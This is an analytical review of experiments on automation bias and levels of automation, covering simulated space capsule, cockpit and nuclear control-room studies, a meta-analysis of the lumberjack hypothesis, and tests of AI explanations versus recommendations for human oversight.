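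An early failure also made people check more thoroughly. In the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary evidence, against 92.0% for those who had not. Their trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered as the aid kept getting diagnoses right, but their checking stayed at the higher level throughout. A hospital that surveyed staff about their trust in a system could therefore misjudge how thoroughly they checked it.

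A warning alone did much less, since the same training had told all the participants to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The later results support this conclusion for instructions. They also support it for training if "prevent" means eliminating every error, since two people who had experienced a failure still followed the aid when it next failed. But a fall from nine errors to two would be worth having if it lasted, and the experiment cannot show whether it would last for months.

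Other research suggests that such training helps only with the kind of failure people practise on. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used an earlier version of the space capsule with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. They warned all 24 participants, again engineering students, that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told them which faults they had detected. The aid never gave a wrong diagnosis in training.

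In the test that followed, the aid stayed silent during two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one. When no alarm was on, participants who had experienced silent failures in training checked the system more often (19.1 clicks per minute) than those who had only been warned (14.4). At the first silent failure, 18% of the trained group missed the fault, compared with 80% of the warned group. At the second, 18% and 22% missed it. The warned group had apparently learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training.

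Training on silent failures did not help participants catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of participants followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group, and those trained on silent failures had not checked the aid's earlier diagnoses any more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more carefully, but not to watch more closely for missed alarms. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and go on trusting the others. Nurses who have practised on an infusion pump that stops without warning may therefore be no better at spotting a pump that delivers the wrong dose.

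Incomplete checking also accounted for more of the errors in this experiment. Four-fifths of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the evidence. Over the first nine faults, the people who later caught the error had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later missed it. In the 2012 experiments, where participants opened nearly all the essential readings, inattention accounted for a larger share of the errors. Getting people to open more of the evidence should therefore help where they open little of it, but beyond a certain point, opening more will not prevent most of the remaining errors.

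Overall error rates also varied widely. Among people encountering their first failure, 36% followed the acting aid in the first 2012 experiment and 20% followed the same aid in the second, where participants had an extra practice session. In the earlier experiment, 74% followed the recommending aid. These gaps are larger than any between the three aids in the direct comparison, so training and task details may matter at least as much as whether an aid informs or acts.

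### Taking over when the aid is gone

In block 5 of the main experiment, participants worked without their aids. After two hours of receiving diagnoses from the aids, they diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had in block 1, and they did it faster, probably because of practice. The experiment showed no sign that reading diagnoses had weakened their ability to make their own.

When controlling the oxygen by hand, participants who had used the informing or recommending aid kept it in range better than they had in block 1, while those who had used the acting aid did slightly worse than in block 1. The difference was statistically significant when Manzey and colleagues compared the acting group with the other two groups combined, but they describe the evidence as weak. The difference probably has more to do with missed practice than with fading skill, because the other participants had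 spent two more hours controlling the system by hand than the acting group.

The difference therefore appeared between recommending and acting. Memory research on the generation effect suggested that it would appear between informing and recommending, where people stop working out the answer for themselves. But this part of the experiment tested how well people worked the controls, which users of the recommending aid had been doing all along. It does not show whether they could have planned the right actions without a list.

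A 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris supports the same conclusion. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, participants did a planning task with varying amounts of computer support and then had to return to doing it alone. They took longer to make decisions than before, and the decline was greatest in the group that had used an expert system that acted with their consent, much like the acting aid in the space capsule. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study of a changing process also found the most trouble with aids that carried out the actions.

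In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result with essentially the same simulated capsule. They compared an aid that gave a diagnosis and recommended actions with one that also carried out the actions unless the participant vetoed them. The second aid is usually ranked as more automated than one that waits for approval. Yet according to Manzey and colleagues, its users spent more time checking the diagnoses and coped better by hand after the automation failed completely.

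The length of the veto window may explain the extra checking. The aid waited for a fixed time before acting, so participants couldn't speed up the repair by agreeing quickly and lost no time by looking at the evidence while they waited. With an aid that acts on approval, every second of checking delays the repair. This suggests that a doctor could check a dose change more carefully if the pump waits a minute before making it than if the pump makes it when the doctor presses "approve", although a doctor with other patients might leave during that minute.

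This comparison alone is weak evidence. Manzey and colleagues warn that its results are hard to interpret because the two groups worked under different time pressure and practice had strong effects. Later in their article, they cite the same study as agreeing with their own findings on takeover, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier description of it. The result on checking is clearer than the result on takeover.

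Manzey and colleagues favour medium levels of automation, such as their recommending aid, as a compromise between benefits and drawbacks. But their results give little reason to prefer it to the informing aid. Users of the two aids were almost equal in speed and in control of the oxygen, and they kept their manual skills equally well. The recommending aid had one more user who followed the wrong diagnosis, which is too small a difference to count against it.

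### Where a wrong recommendation did more harm

Several other experiments did find that later-stage aids cause more trouble when they are wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also told them what to do.

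Both displays helped the pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was larger with the command display, and larger when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots tended to follow the wrong advice even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

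Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 in a simulated military command task. According to Manzey and colleagues, Rovira's team compared an aid that only supplied information with three levels of aid for making the decision. Accurate aids of every kind improved performance, but inaccurate ones made decisions less accurate than no aid did. The harm was greatest when they recommended one specific choice as the best.

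In an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014), 36 people steered a simulated robotic arm with automation that recommended camera views and helped control the arm's path. Later stages of automation improved performance and reduced workload when everything worked, but led to severe losses when the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed. Li and colleagues therefore prefer a medium stage of automation for this kind of work. Their measure combines noticing the failure with recovering from it, so a bad result could mean that a person missed the problem or that they saw it but could not steer well enough to avoid it.

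These results don't strictly contradict the space capsule experiment, which was too small to rule out a sizeable advantage for the informing aid. Sarter and Schroeder had even fewer people in each group, but every pilot flew 20 approaches, so they could compare how the same pilot performed with accurate advice and with inaccurate advice.

The difference may also come from how much work remained after the aid had given its information. In the space capsule, each diagnosis pointed to a matching repair on a menu, so anyone who believed the diagnosis had in effect chosen the repair, whether or not the aid recommended it. The informing aid therefore came close to giving the answer, as brain-scan software does for a radiologist. In an aircraft with ice on the tailplane, a command display tells the pilot how to respond. A pilot who is told only about the ice still has to decide how to fly, and may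 notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies.

If this is right, an informing aid should give people a better chance of catching its mistakes when they still have real thinking to do after reading its output, and little advantage when the output already settles what to do. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, because neither experiment varied how much thinking was left to the person. It also covers only the difference between informing and recommending, not whether people catch fewer mistakes when the aid carries out its own recommendation. Of these experiments, the space capsule study makes that comparison most directly. Seven people followed the wrong diagnosis when they had to carry out the actions themselves, and five did when the aid would carry them out.

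## The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Experiments with 14 people per group can easily miss real differences between aids, and those in the last section had conflicting results on which aids do harm. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) looked for an overall pattern by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They concluded that the lumberjack hypothesis holds across degrees of automation. Later writers often repeat their second conclusion, that the harm is most likely to appear at a "critical boundary", where the machine goes from analysing information to selecting actions.

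The first conclusion has moderate support. The second depends on two experiments from the same laboratory, and neither shows a break at that boundary.

### Turning results into ranks

A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, which measure how much groups differ. Few of the original articles reported any, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, giving manual work a 0 and the least automated aid a 1. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, and two conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant at the 5% level.

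They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a better result and −1 if every step goes with a worse one. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of conditions and counts the pairs in which the more automated condition did better (*C*), the pairs in which it did worse (*D*), and the pairs that tied (*T*). If *N* is the total number of pairs,

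**tau = (C − D) ÷ √(N × (N − T))**

Suppose a hospital tries three aids: one displays a diagnosis, one recommends a treatment, and one also runs the infusion pump. Nurses work fastest with the third aid, and their speed doesn't differ significantly between the other two. The three aids form three pairs. In the two pairs that include the third aid, nurses are faster with more automation, so *C* is 2 and *D* is 0. The remaining pair is a tie, so *T* is 1. Tau is therefore 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.816. If the nurses had been slowest with the third aid, tau would be −0.816.

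Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the taus, counting every experiment equally, and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

The method shows how consistently results rise or fall with automation, but not by how much. An experiment that compares only two conditions can produce a tau of only −1, 0 or +1. A small experiment that finds a large problem can count for less than a large one that finds a trivial problem, because tau is 0 when the difference is not significant. For example, if 1,000 nurses are 2% slower to take over after using the more automated of two aids, and the difference is significant, tau is −1. If 20 nurses are 30% slower and the difference is not significant, tau is 0.

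### The overall averages

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Main task, after a return to manual work | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +.29 | .042 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

These figures come from the article's table of results, which differs from its text in places. The text gives the average for other tasks as +.03, apparently a misprint. Even the higher figure comes from only three of the eight experiments, since the other five had a tau of zero.

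The firmest result is that people did better at routine work with more automation. This was true in 12 of the 16 experiments, while three found no relation and one found the reverse. Some of this benefit comes from having any aid at all, because the rankings could include people who worked without one.

It is less certain that more automation worsens manual performance when people have to take over. Five of the nine experiments found this effect. The meta-analysis used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the p value to about .06, just above the usual threshold. The evidence still leans towards the hypothesis. Eight experiments have figures for both routine work and takeover, and tau is lower for takeover in seven of them. In the eighth, both are zero. But there are too few experiments to support Onnasch and colleagues'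 claim that their results "fairly conclusively confirm" the hypothesis.

The workload result is weaker than the table suggests. With 12 experiments, the t value in the table (−1.284) corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, twice the printed value. The results were also mixed, with people reporting less workload with more automation in six experiments and more workload in two. A pump that sets the dose itself may save a nurse that work, but she may then have to work out what the pump is doing.

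Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about situation awareness because they had so few data. Their measures are also a problem, because the meta-analysis accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as whether people followed a machine's wrong advice, as well as direct questions about the state of the system. In the space capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who worked by hand made far fewer such errors than people with aids, and the three aids did not differ significantly. Ranking the manual group first and tying the other three gives a tau of −3 ÷ √(6 × 3), or −.707, which matches the table's figure for situation awareness in that experiment. The meta-analysis therefore seems to count this result as evidence that awareness falls as automation increases, although errors did not increase from the informing aid to the acting one.

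### What counted as a failure

In this meta-analysis, return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task by hand after the automation has stopped completely. An example is how well a nurse sets the dose after an infusion pump switches itself off. The term does not cover a nurse's failure to notice that a running pump is delivering the wrong dose.

This excludes some of the strongest evidence that later-stage aids do harm. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, inaccurate advice hurt pilots' performance more when a display recommended actions than when it only described the ice. The table gives that experiment a tau of +1 for routine performance and no entry for takeover or situation awareness. The military command experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations of a single best choice did the most damage, also has no entry for takeover or situation awareness.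 Both experiments therefore raise the average for automation's benefits but do not count toward the averages for its costs.

The meta-analysis has no separate category for checking. At most, a lack of checking could count as an indirect sign of poor situation awareness. The average for takeover is therefore a poor guide to whether people spend less time checking a system that acts or catch fewer of its wrong outputs.

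### The claimed boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues looked for features that might explain why some experiments found larger trade-offs than others. They singled out six experiments comparing aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. For these six, they report an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 in the full set.

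They attribute this to the generation effect, which should help people who choose actions themselves to cope when the automation stops. If they are right, a doctor who gets used to recommended treatments is less prepared to work without the software, even if the doctor still places every order.

Three of the six are the experiments by Manzey, Sarter, Rovira and their colleagues. The others are by Crocoll and Coury (1990), Cummings and Mitchell (2007), and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011). The results table lists the following taus for them.

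| Experiment | Routine performance | Return to manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +.71 | No data |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | No data |
| Manzey and colleagues | +.91 | −.82 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | +1 | −1 |
| Rovira and colleagues | +.84 | No data |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | No data |

Only two of the six measured a return to manual work. Their average is −.91, so the reported −.90 must describe these two alone. Both used the simulated space capsule and came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. Without them, the average for takeover shrinks from −.34 to −.17 across the remaining seven experiments, with a one-tailed p of about .14. The two experiments therefore provide much of the evidence for the lumberjack hypothesis and all the takeover evidence for the boundary. (The six figures for routine performance average +.74, and the article does not explain why it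 gives +.68.)

Manzey and colleagues did compare an aid that informed users with one that recommended actions, but only users of the aid that carried out actions itself controlled the oxygen slightly worse by hand afterwards than at the start. This puts the boundary between recommending an action and carrying it out, one stage later than claimed.

The tau for that experiment cannot show this. Tau is −.816 whether the informing and recommending aids tie and the acting aid does worse, or the informing aid does better and the other two tie. An average of such figures can suggest that people take over less well after more automation, but finding the stage at which the decline starts requires going back to the comparisons between individual aids.

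### Reichenbach's experiment with tired operators

Reichenbach and colleagues gave 16 engineering students an aid that only diagnosed faults and another 16 an aid that also carried out the repair plan once the participant confirmed it. They did not test an aid that recommended repairs without carrying them out, so their experiment cannot show whether a break comes before or after that level of automation. Everyone did one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. As in the 2012 experiment, people worked by hand before and after using their aid.

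People using the acting aid found faults as quickly at night as during the day. Those using the informing aid were slower at night when they first received it, but they caught up. After the aids were removed, people who had used the acting aid were considerably slower at night than during the day, while those who had used the informing aid were not.

The tau of −1 for takeover apparently comes from this result, which is about fatigue as much as automation. The p values were .05 for the speed of finding faults and just under .09 for control of the oxygen. The meta-analysis was supposed to assign different ranks only when p was below .05, so it is unclear how this experiment received the strongest possible score.

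Tired people, however, checked more carefully and were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, seven of the 16 people working during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 working at night. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that people who know they are tired take extra care, or use checking to keep themselves awake.

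The kind of aid did not significantly affect how much people checked it or how many were misled. With about eight people per aid in each session, the experiment could have missed a large difference in errors. People who used an aid that acted for them had more trouble taking over at night, even though they had not checked it measurably less. If a hospital found that its night staff checked a pump's doses carefully, it still could not assume they were ready to work without the pump.

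### Other explanations and later work

Both experiments behind the −.90 compared an aid that informs with one that acts, which is a large step in automation. Their larger declines in takeover performance may come from the size of that step rather than from crossing a particular boundary. The 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, which is not among the six, has a tau of −.84 for takeover, so a similar decline can appear in a comparison that Onnasch and colleagues did not count as crossing the boundary.

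A boundary may still exist for a different outcome, which is whether people catch wrong outputs. The results with wrong advice in the cockpit and the command task suggest that recommending an action can mislead people more than describing the situation. The figure of −.90 is not evidence for this boundary.

Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that they had few experiments and only ranked data. Sorting results into significant and non-significant may also have made them underestimate the trends, and ranks cannot show whether the harm rises steadily or jumps at some point. They found no sign that participants' expertise, the number of other tasks or the design of the display changed the trade-off, but they warn that they had too little data to conclude that good displays don't help.

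They also question the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation, since each increase seems to add some risk. If having to take over from the automation is a serious concern, they recommend keeping people involved to some extent in both choosing and carrying out actions. The takeover evidence supports involvement in carrying out actions better than involvement in choosing them.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness. They also object that most of the participants were students. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the hypothesis against their criticism.

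More recent meta-analyses address related questions. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. The studies compared adaptive systems with manual work or fixed automation, so they do not show whether a fixed aid that informs is safer than a fixed aid that acts. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (2025) covers only partly automated cars.

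*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness also performed moderately better. This fits the idea that losing track of a system makes taking over harder. However, because the association is only moderate, the space capsule results could still be explained by users of the acting aid having had less practice at the controls.

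## Simulator studies with professional operators

Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included people who were not students. A licensed plant operator has more skill and more established checking habits than a student who learned to run a simulated space capsule the day before. Operators also work in crews and know how the plant normally behaves. That experience might protect them from the harm seen in the laboratory, but it might also mean they have more skill to lose when they get out of practice, which was Bainbridge's concern.

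### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack hypothesis using data from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear control room and the behaviour of the plant. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme in Norway, had collected the data in 2002 for another purpose.

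Nuclear operators follow set procedures step by step, and in this experiment a computer system took over some of that work. Eight crews each worked once without the system and once at each of three degrees of automation.

Every session began with a half-hour test of the pressure relief system, in which 16 small pilot valves opened and closed. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant was not in the state the next step required. The crew was supposed to close a block valve to isolate the stuck one. Later, a disturbance such as a leak set off the relief system again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. An automatic reactor shutdown then exposed the fault a third time.

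Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of automation on workload or on how well crews handled the fault. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts.

The rise in awareness is less certain than it sounds. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, gives a p value of .05 for the overall comparison of the four conditions, right at the usual threshold. The evidence for a steady upward trend is stronger, and they estimate that the trend accounts for 30% of the relevant variation in scores. However, the reported statistics imply that they analysed 22 individual operators. Members of a crew go through the same events, so their scores may rise and fall together. If the analysis treated those scores as independent, it overstated the evidence.

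### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers who wrote the meta-analysis, raised five objections to the study, some much stronger than others.

They argue that the study did not test the hypothesis, because a valve failed while the procedure system worked as intended. A test would require the aid itself to break down or make a mistake, such as naming the wrong step. A working aid that helps crews manage faults could easily improve their response.

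This objection is only partly convincing. Software that stops halfway through a test comes close to meeting Wickens's own broad definition of a failure. The crew had to work out what to do next, so the experiment provides some evidence about taking over, but none about catching a wrong instruction. The software stopping is like an infusion pump stopping because its tube is blocked, rather than continuing to run at the wrong dose.

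The crews also faced a stuck valve in all four sessions, so it was hardly a surprise after the first, and Wickens expects the first failure to do the most harm. The task still wasn't trivial, since some crews never worked out that they should close the block valve.

The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Someone who understands the plant well could score highly without following events closely. Operators had also already seen how the scenario turned out when they gave their ratings.

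Jamieson and Skraaning fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that the meta-analysis also accepted indirect measures of awareness. That is a reason to doubt the meta-analysis on this point, but it does not improve their own measure. Their study probably cannot show whether operators kept track of the plant better or worse with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues also suspect that eight crews were too few to reveal a loss in performance. With that many crews, a comparison between two degrees of automation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.15 times its standard deviation across crews. For example, if the delay caused by automation had a standard deviation of 30 seconds across crews, the average delay would have to be about 35 seconds. A shorter delay could still matter in an emergency.

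Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They estimated the statistical power of this analysis at 94%, a figure that depends on the assumed effect size. The analysis makes a large loss in performance unlikely in these scenarios, but a small one remains possible.

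Another objection, which Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge, is that they did not measure routine performance. They therefore could not test the trade-off that the hypothesis predicts. This limitation matters less for human oversight, because researchers can look for harm after a failure without knowing how much the automation helped beforehand.

Jamieson and Skraaning did, however, classify their results inconsistently. In a 2018 table that uses the meta-analysis's ranking method, they gave this experiment a zero for routine performance and left the column for a return to manual work empty. By 2019 they presented the experiment as a test of performance after a failure. The earlier classification fits the objection that the aid never failed.

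Wickens and colleagues' last objection is that the published article gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty carrying out the procedures. Both effects were clear, and the slides themselves list the difficulty ratings as support for the lumberjack hypothesis.

The ratings deserve attention, since professionals may notice a problem before it shows up in eight crews' response times. But operators might have disliked the system because it was new to them, and, as in the space capsule experiments, what people say about a machine can be a poor guide to how they oversee it. The ratings are evidence that the automation felt harder to work with, but only weak evidence that it made crews less able to respond.

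Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. One experiment with one kind of fault and a doubtful measure of awareness is not enough to support that conclusion. Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open, which fits the evidence better. But if it is open, designers also cannot assume that laboratory results apply to control rooms.

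### Other professionals, other simulators

The slides describe another experiment on automated procedures from 2002, this time on a simulator at the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Judging by the statistics, only six people took part. The slides describe most of them as engineers, although a later table lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures, so the experiment is weak evidence about crews who depend on such a system.

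In a 2009 study at Halden, the automation did far more, taking a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers looked for signs that operators had lost track of what was happening, using awareness scores, task performance, video, interviews and button presses by a plant expert who was watching. They identified 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators seemed to be following events. After experts examined the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it cannot show whether the same crews would have done better with less automation.

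Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with experienced air traffic controllers. They simulated Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes, and gave the controllers an aid for detecting conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close to each other). When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without the aid than with it.

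The difference in the second experiment may be due to chance (reported p = .14). If it is real, an aid that leaves the response to experts can still cause them to miss things. Metzger and Parasuraman compared having an aid with having none, so their result does not show whether a system that acts on its own would have been worse.

Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table lists their own experiment alongside the four from the meta-analysis that did not use students. Most of the entries are zero, and Jamieson and Skraaning see little evidence in the table that the degree of automation predicts performance, workload or awareness in complex work. But a zero means only that no difference was statistically significant. The experiment by Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and the one by Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. Metzger and Parasuraman report that a reliable aid improved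 performance and reduced workload, yet all the entries for their work are zero.

Like the meta-analysis, the table leaves out how wrong advice harmed the performance of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots. Their experiment is still the best evidence from professionals that recommending actions can be riskier than only providing information. The nuclear study does not contradict it, because the procedure system never gave the crews wrong advice.

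*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated task of controlling a steam generator. The best combined results came from two of the more automated arrangements, high automation and "consensual operation", in which the person and the machine act by agreement. This is evidence against a general rule that operators do best with little automation. It does not show which arrangement is easiest to oversee, because a system with the best combined score can still be hard to take over from.

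### Whether levels describe real work

The argument over the nuclear study is part of a wider dispute about whether levels of automation are a useful concept. In 2018, the human factors researcher David Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he defended the concept as useful to designers and called for more detailed models. In a response, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that he was reluctant to discard levels before anyone had a suitable replacement.

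Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not useful, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to trust it. They also doubt that making the model more detailed would help, because a detailed model needs data on how people perform under many combinations of task and automation. They do not think researchers will ever have the resources to collect those data.

Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy, but experience with training and flying convinced them that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different ways, and many of these combinations have no obvious order. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

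Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing levels of automation asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. This is weaker evidence, since people at one workshop may have had many reasons to keep quiet. Kaber could point to the car industry, which has adopted a standard with six levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the standard is simple partly because it leaves out features such as automatic emergency braking, which also control the car.

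Their own attempt to measure levels had similar problems. In a 1998 simulator study, two plant experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm their classification from records of what the automatic equipment had done. They counted how often automatic devices acted, added up how long they were active, and subtracted the work operators did by hand. None of the calculations matched the experts' judgement, and the researchers could justify almost any classification by choosing the right formula.

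These examples are a good reason not to assign a single level of automation to a whole cockpit or control room, but a weaker reason not to classify each function by whether it informs, recommends or acts. An airline may be unable to say whether an autopilot without an automatic throttle is more automated than an automatic throttle without an autopilot, but it can still say that the autopilot steers the aircraft and that a traffic display does not. Sheridan and Verplank had limited their scale to single steps for much the same reason.

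Interactions between the functions are a harder problem. A nuclear crew that follows a procedure by hand still relies on hundreds of automatic devices, and changing one function may change how operators attend to the others. Experiments on a single aid do not capture these interactions. Jamieson and Skraaning add that levels of automation do not help designers decide some questions, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates them, and which crew member should do it.

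### Showing crews what the automation is doing

If the right level of automation is hard to choose, designers might instead make the automation easier to follow, as Wickens had suggested. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this idea with licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed the activity of automatic devices that control individual parts of the plant. Some keep a temperature or pressure steady, some block unsafe actions, and some switch groups of equipment on or off in a fixed order. Crews performed better when they could see what these devices were doing. In the third experiment, the automation took control of the plant and carried out procedures. Separate displays showed its activity, but crews did not perform better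 with them.

One possible explanation is that a crew can use a fact about a single device immediately. If the display shows that a controller is holding a valve open, the operator knows why the pressure is falling. To follow a system carrying out a whole procedure, the operator has to know which step it has reached, why it selected that step and what it will do next. Reading all this may take almost as much attention as doing the procedure. But the third experiment also used a different kind of display, so the problem may have been the display's design rather than the amount of automation.

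Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, note that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. It can mean that people see into the automation and know what it is doing. In fields such as remote control and computer networks, it can mean that people see through the technology and hardly notice it. A pump that adjusts itself silently is transparent only in the second sense, so a hospital that wants staff to know what a pump is doing could ask for a "transparent" one and get a pump that doesn't show them.

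They also reviewed tests of the leading model for designing displays that let people see what automation is doing. Researchers developed the model for military decision aids. More information improved task performance in some tests but not others. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and the displays differed so much between experiments that it was hard to tell what had been tested. Neither these tests nor the nuclear experiments give designers good reason to rely on a more detailed display to keep people ready to take over from automation that carries out whole procedures.

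## Experiments with AI advice: evidence alone against a recommendation

Even the space capsule aid that only informed users named a fault, which nearly determined the repair. AI researchers have tested displays that give only facts or arguments about a case and leave the person to work out the answer. The person makes the final decision in all these experiments, so they compare informing with recommending and do not test systems that act. Most participants were laypeople working online, but the groups were usually several times larger than those in the main space capsule experiment.

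### What people learn from an explanation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions, and participants answered the first without help, the second with the help being tested, and the third without help. Improvement on the second question shows that the help worked, and improvement on the third shows that participants learned something.

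The table gives improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. For example, someone who goes from 60% correct to 70% has gained 10 of the 40 points available, a score of 0.25. The last column covers facts for which the same people had no AI help and found out only whether their answer was right.

| What the AI showed | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
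| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after the person had chosen | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions, but only the explanation alone helped people learn more than they did without AI. Gajos and Mamykina found the same result when they repeated that experiment with new participants.

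Someone who sees a recommendation can accept it and ignore the accompanying fact about avocados, but without the recommendation they have to work out which meal the fact supports. This fits the generation effect, which suggests that people lose most when a machine starts to supply the answer.

The three rows come from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to one design or another. The screen also drew attention to the explanation in one experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26). The test measured only what participants remembered within a single short session.

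The simulated AI was also always right, so these experiments cannot show whether people would catch a wrong explanation. They are more relevant to whether people can take over from the software, since a doctor who learns from its explanations should cope better without it.

### Evidence for and against every option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed evaluative AI, a design in which the system may rule out unlikely options but need not recommend one. The decision-maker chooses a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could review the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for influenza.

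*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this comparison with 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each person saw 12 houses, which the researchers had picked so that the AI model was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when the model was right |
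|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The evidence for the model's answer, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every price range | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Giving people evidence on every option instead of a recommendation raised the catch rate from about 26% to 47%, but also raised the false-override rate from about 18% to 24%. People took no longer, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. This is the clearest experimental support for the view that people oversee an aid better when it gives them information than when it recommends a choice.

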